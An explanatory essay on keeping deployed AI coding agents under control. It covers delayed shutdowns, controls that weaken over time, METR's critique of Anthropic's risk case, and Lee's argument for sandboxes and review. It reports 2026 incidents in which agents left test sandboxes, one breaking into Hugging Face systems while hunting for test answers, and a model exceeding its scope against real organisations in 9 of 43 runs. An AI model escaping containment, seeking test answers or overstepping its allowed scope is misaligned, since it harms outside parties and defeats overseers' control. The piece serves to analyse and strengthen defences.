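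Carlucci and colleagues used methods for examining how the parts of a system control and inform one another. They applied them to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One hazard they found was a stop command that arrives too late. The person in charge recognises the problem and gives the right command, but the warning has waited in a queue or approval has taken too long.

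The public documents describe a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. At PocketOS, the agent needed only nine seconds to delete the production database. If the shop's agents issue four mistaken $40 refunds a minute, an alert arrives after 30 minutes and a manager takes another 20 to approve a shutdown, the loss is:

4 × $40 × 50 = $8,000

A $500 daily cap on automated refunds would hold the loss to $500 without waiting for anyone to react.

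Controls can also weaken during ordinary use. Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways this could happen, which would look something like this in the shop:

| What changes | How it could happen in the shop |
|---|---|
| Several controls weaken together | Exceptions to the access limits accumulate, someone removes alerts that never found anything, and reviewers have more changes to read |
| A new model arrives | The agent behaves differently overnight, but the alerts are still tuned to the old model |
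| The agent's work becomes the standard | The agent writes tests and documentation that people later use to judge its code |
| Explanations influence review | A reviewer reads the agent's reasons first and looks for confirmation in the code |

Each adjustment in the first row can be reasonable by itself, but they all come from the same pressure to save time, so they reduce the shop's protection together.

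These patterns are plausible but unconfirmed. Carlucci and colleagues studied descriptions of how companies are supposed to work and did not observe the work itself. Other analysts might identify different hazards, and the method behind the table assumes that agents aren't trying to evade the controls. The rising approval rates that Yu, Jia and colleagues found are consistent with gradual weakening but don't confirm it.

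A deployer can watch for this kind of decline by tracking numbers such as how old its access exceptions are, how long it takes to act on an alert and how many changes each reviewer handles. It should also name someone who can reduce an agent's access. In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to expand an agent's use but none with authority to cut it back, though companies may have such a role internally.

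*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies the same approach outside coding, to algorithms in public services. In one hypothetical case, a citizen loses eligibility for benefits because a model makes an error, people trust the automation too much, the model's reasoning is opaque, and nobody acts in time. Correcting only the model's error would leave the other conditions in place for the next error.

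### Agents that left their test environments

An enforced limit works only if the agent can't defeat it and people have set it up correctly. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had left test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and entered other organisations' systems.

OpenAI's agent got out of its sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Krentsel and colleagues, it was looking for the answers to its test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models did not have to break out, because a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

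Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. That incident dated from January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

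These figures don't predict how often a shop's coding agent would do the same, because the testers asked agents to attack simulated systems and had switched off or reduced some of the models' usual safeguards. The incidents do show that a deployer should test the limits it sets on an agent before relying on them, and that an agent may continue even when the environment doesn't match its instructions.

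People disagree about how much to blame an agent's environment for its failures. Krentsel and colleagues argue that blocking outside connections and keeping production credentials away from the agents would have contained the incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic initially described its own cases mainly as operational failures. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic also walked back a letter to Congress that had attributed the incidents to misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals.

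Both explanations can be true, since the harm could have been prevented by stronger limits or by a model that stopped once it had evidence that the systems were real. The instructions in Anthropic's cases didn't require the agents to stop and ask for guidance if the environment contradicted what they had been told. A deployer can add that requirement with little effort, though an agent could still fail to follow it.

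### Safety that depends on limited capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Part of its case is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It rates catastrophic harm as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated" by safeguards in one of the most worrying situations, where a model is misaligned in every setting and nobody knows.

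The evaluation group METR reviewed this case in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

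The review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is an informed judgement rather than a test of the models. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

A safety case based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening.

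The shop's sandbox has a similar weakness, although the refund button poses no catastrophic risk. The developer can confirm that the sandbox blocks every route they think to try, but a more capable agent might find one they didn't think of.

### Are outside controls enough?

Timothy Lee argues in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI) that familiar management techniques should keep agents under control. Organisations already delegate work to people whose aims may differ from their own, and they limit the risk by restricting access and reviewing important decisions. Lee thinks access limits suit agents even better than they suit employees, because a company can give each task its own copy of the agent with only the access that task needs.

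Lee found approval prompts so annoying that he gave Claude Code blanket permission for many common commands. He would rather leave the agent alone in a sandbox and review its work before release. He also doubts that competition will force companies to abandon review, since a factory takes months to build and another week spent checking the plans makes little difference.

Lee's argument requires sandboxes that hold, reviewers who recognise bad work and organisations that keep reviewing it. He was writing in 2025, before the containment incidents. A reader objected that a sandbox is useful only if the agent can't hack its way out, and human approval only if the agent can't persuade people to approve its plans. Lee says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, so his case is much weaker for anyone who expects agents to become far more capable than their supervisors. In OpenAI's incident,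 an agent did escape its sandbox, although stronger limits might have contained it.

The evidence on review is mixed. People in Anthropic's experiment approved most dangerous commands, but Claude Code users were more critical of plans, which supports Lee's preference for reviewing proposals rather than individual steps. Many of the pull requests that agents submit to popular open-source projects get no visible review. Lee expects careful review mainly where mistakes have serious consequences, as in banks and hospitals, and the lack of visible review in open-source projects is not evidence of what happens there. His point about factories doesn't apply to refunds or deletions, which can take effect in seconds.

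Cuadron and Gupta advise users to check work before building on it and to report what went wrong, but they call this advice "patches, not a principled approach". They want model builders to produce agents that can recognise and repair their own mistakes without a supervisor. One reason is that outside checks correct only some of the failures. When agents received one message and one chance to repair each failed request, between 26% and 55% of chains still ended incomplete, depending on the model.

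This position assumes that developers can train agents to certify their own work. Current models are far from able to do this, since those that reviewed code on BOBA-Bench did barely better than chance. Even perfect certification against the written record would close only the evaluation gap. An agent could correctly certify that the refund button met every written requirement, and the manager could still refund $4,000 without the owner's approval. The shop would also need outside evidence that the agent's certificates were reliable before it stopped checking the agent's work.

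Lee's methods limit the damage an agent can do, while Cuadron and Gupta want the agent's work to be correct. These are partly different problems, because a sandbox doesn't improve the code written inside it, and even an agent that writes excellent code may need limits on its access.

They differ more clearly on whether people will always need to check. Lee describes a chief executive who sees the plans for a factory and realises she forgot to mention an important goal. This is a requirement gap, and Krentsel and colleagues' argument supports Lee here, because a more capable agent still lacks the authority to decide what the company wants.

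But Krentsel and colleagues don't share Lee's confidence in containment. They advise deployers to treat agent-written software as possibly compromised, assume that isolation can fail, and keep the most sensitive code and credentials separate, so that an agent that escapes its sandbox has less to misuse.
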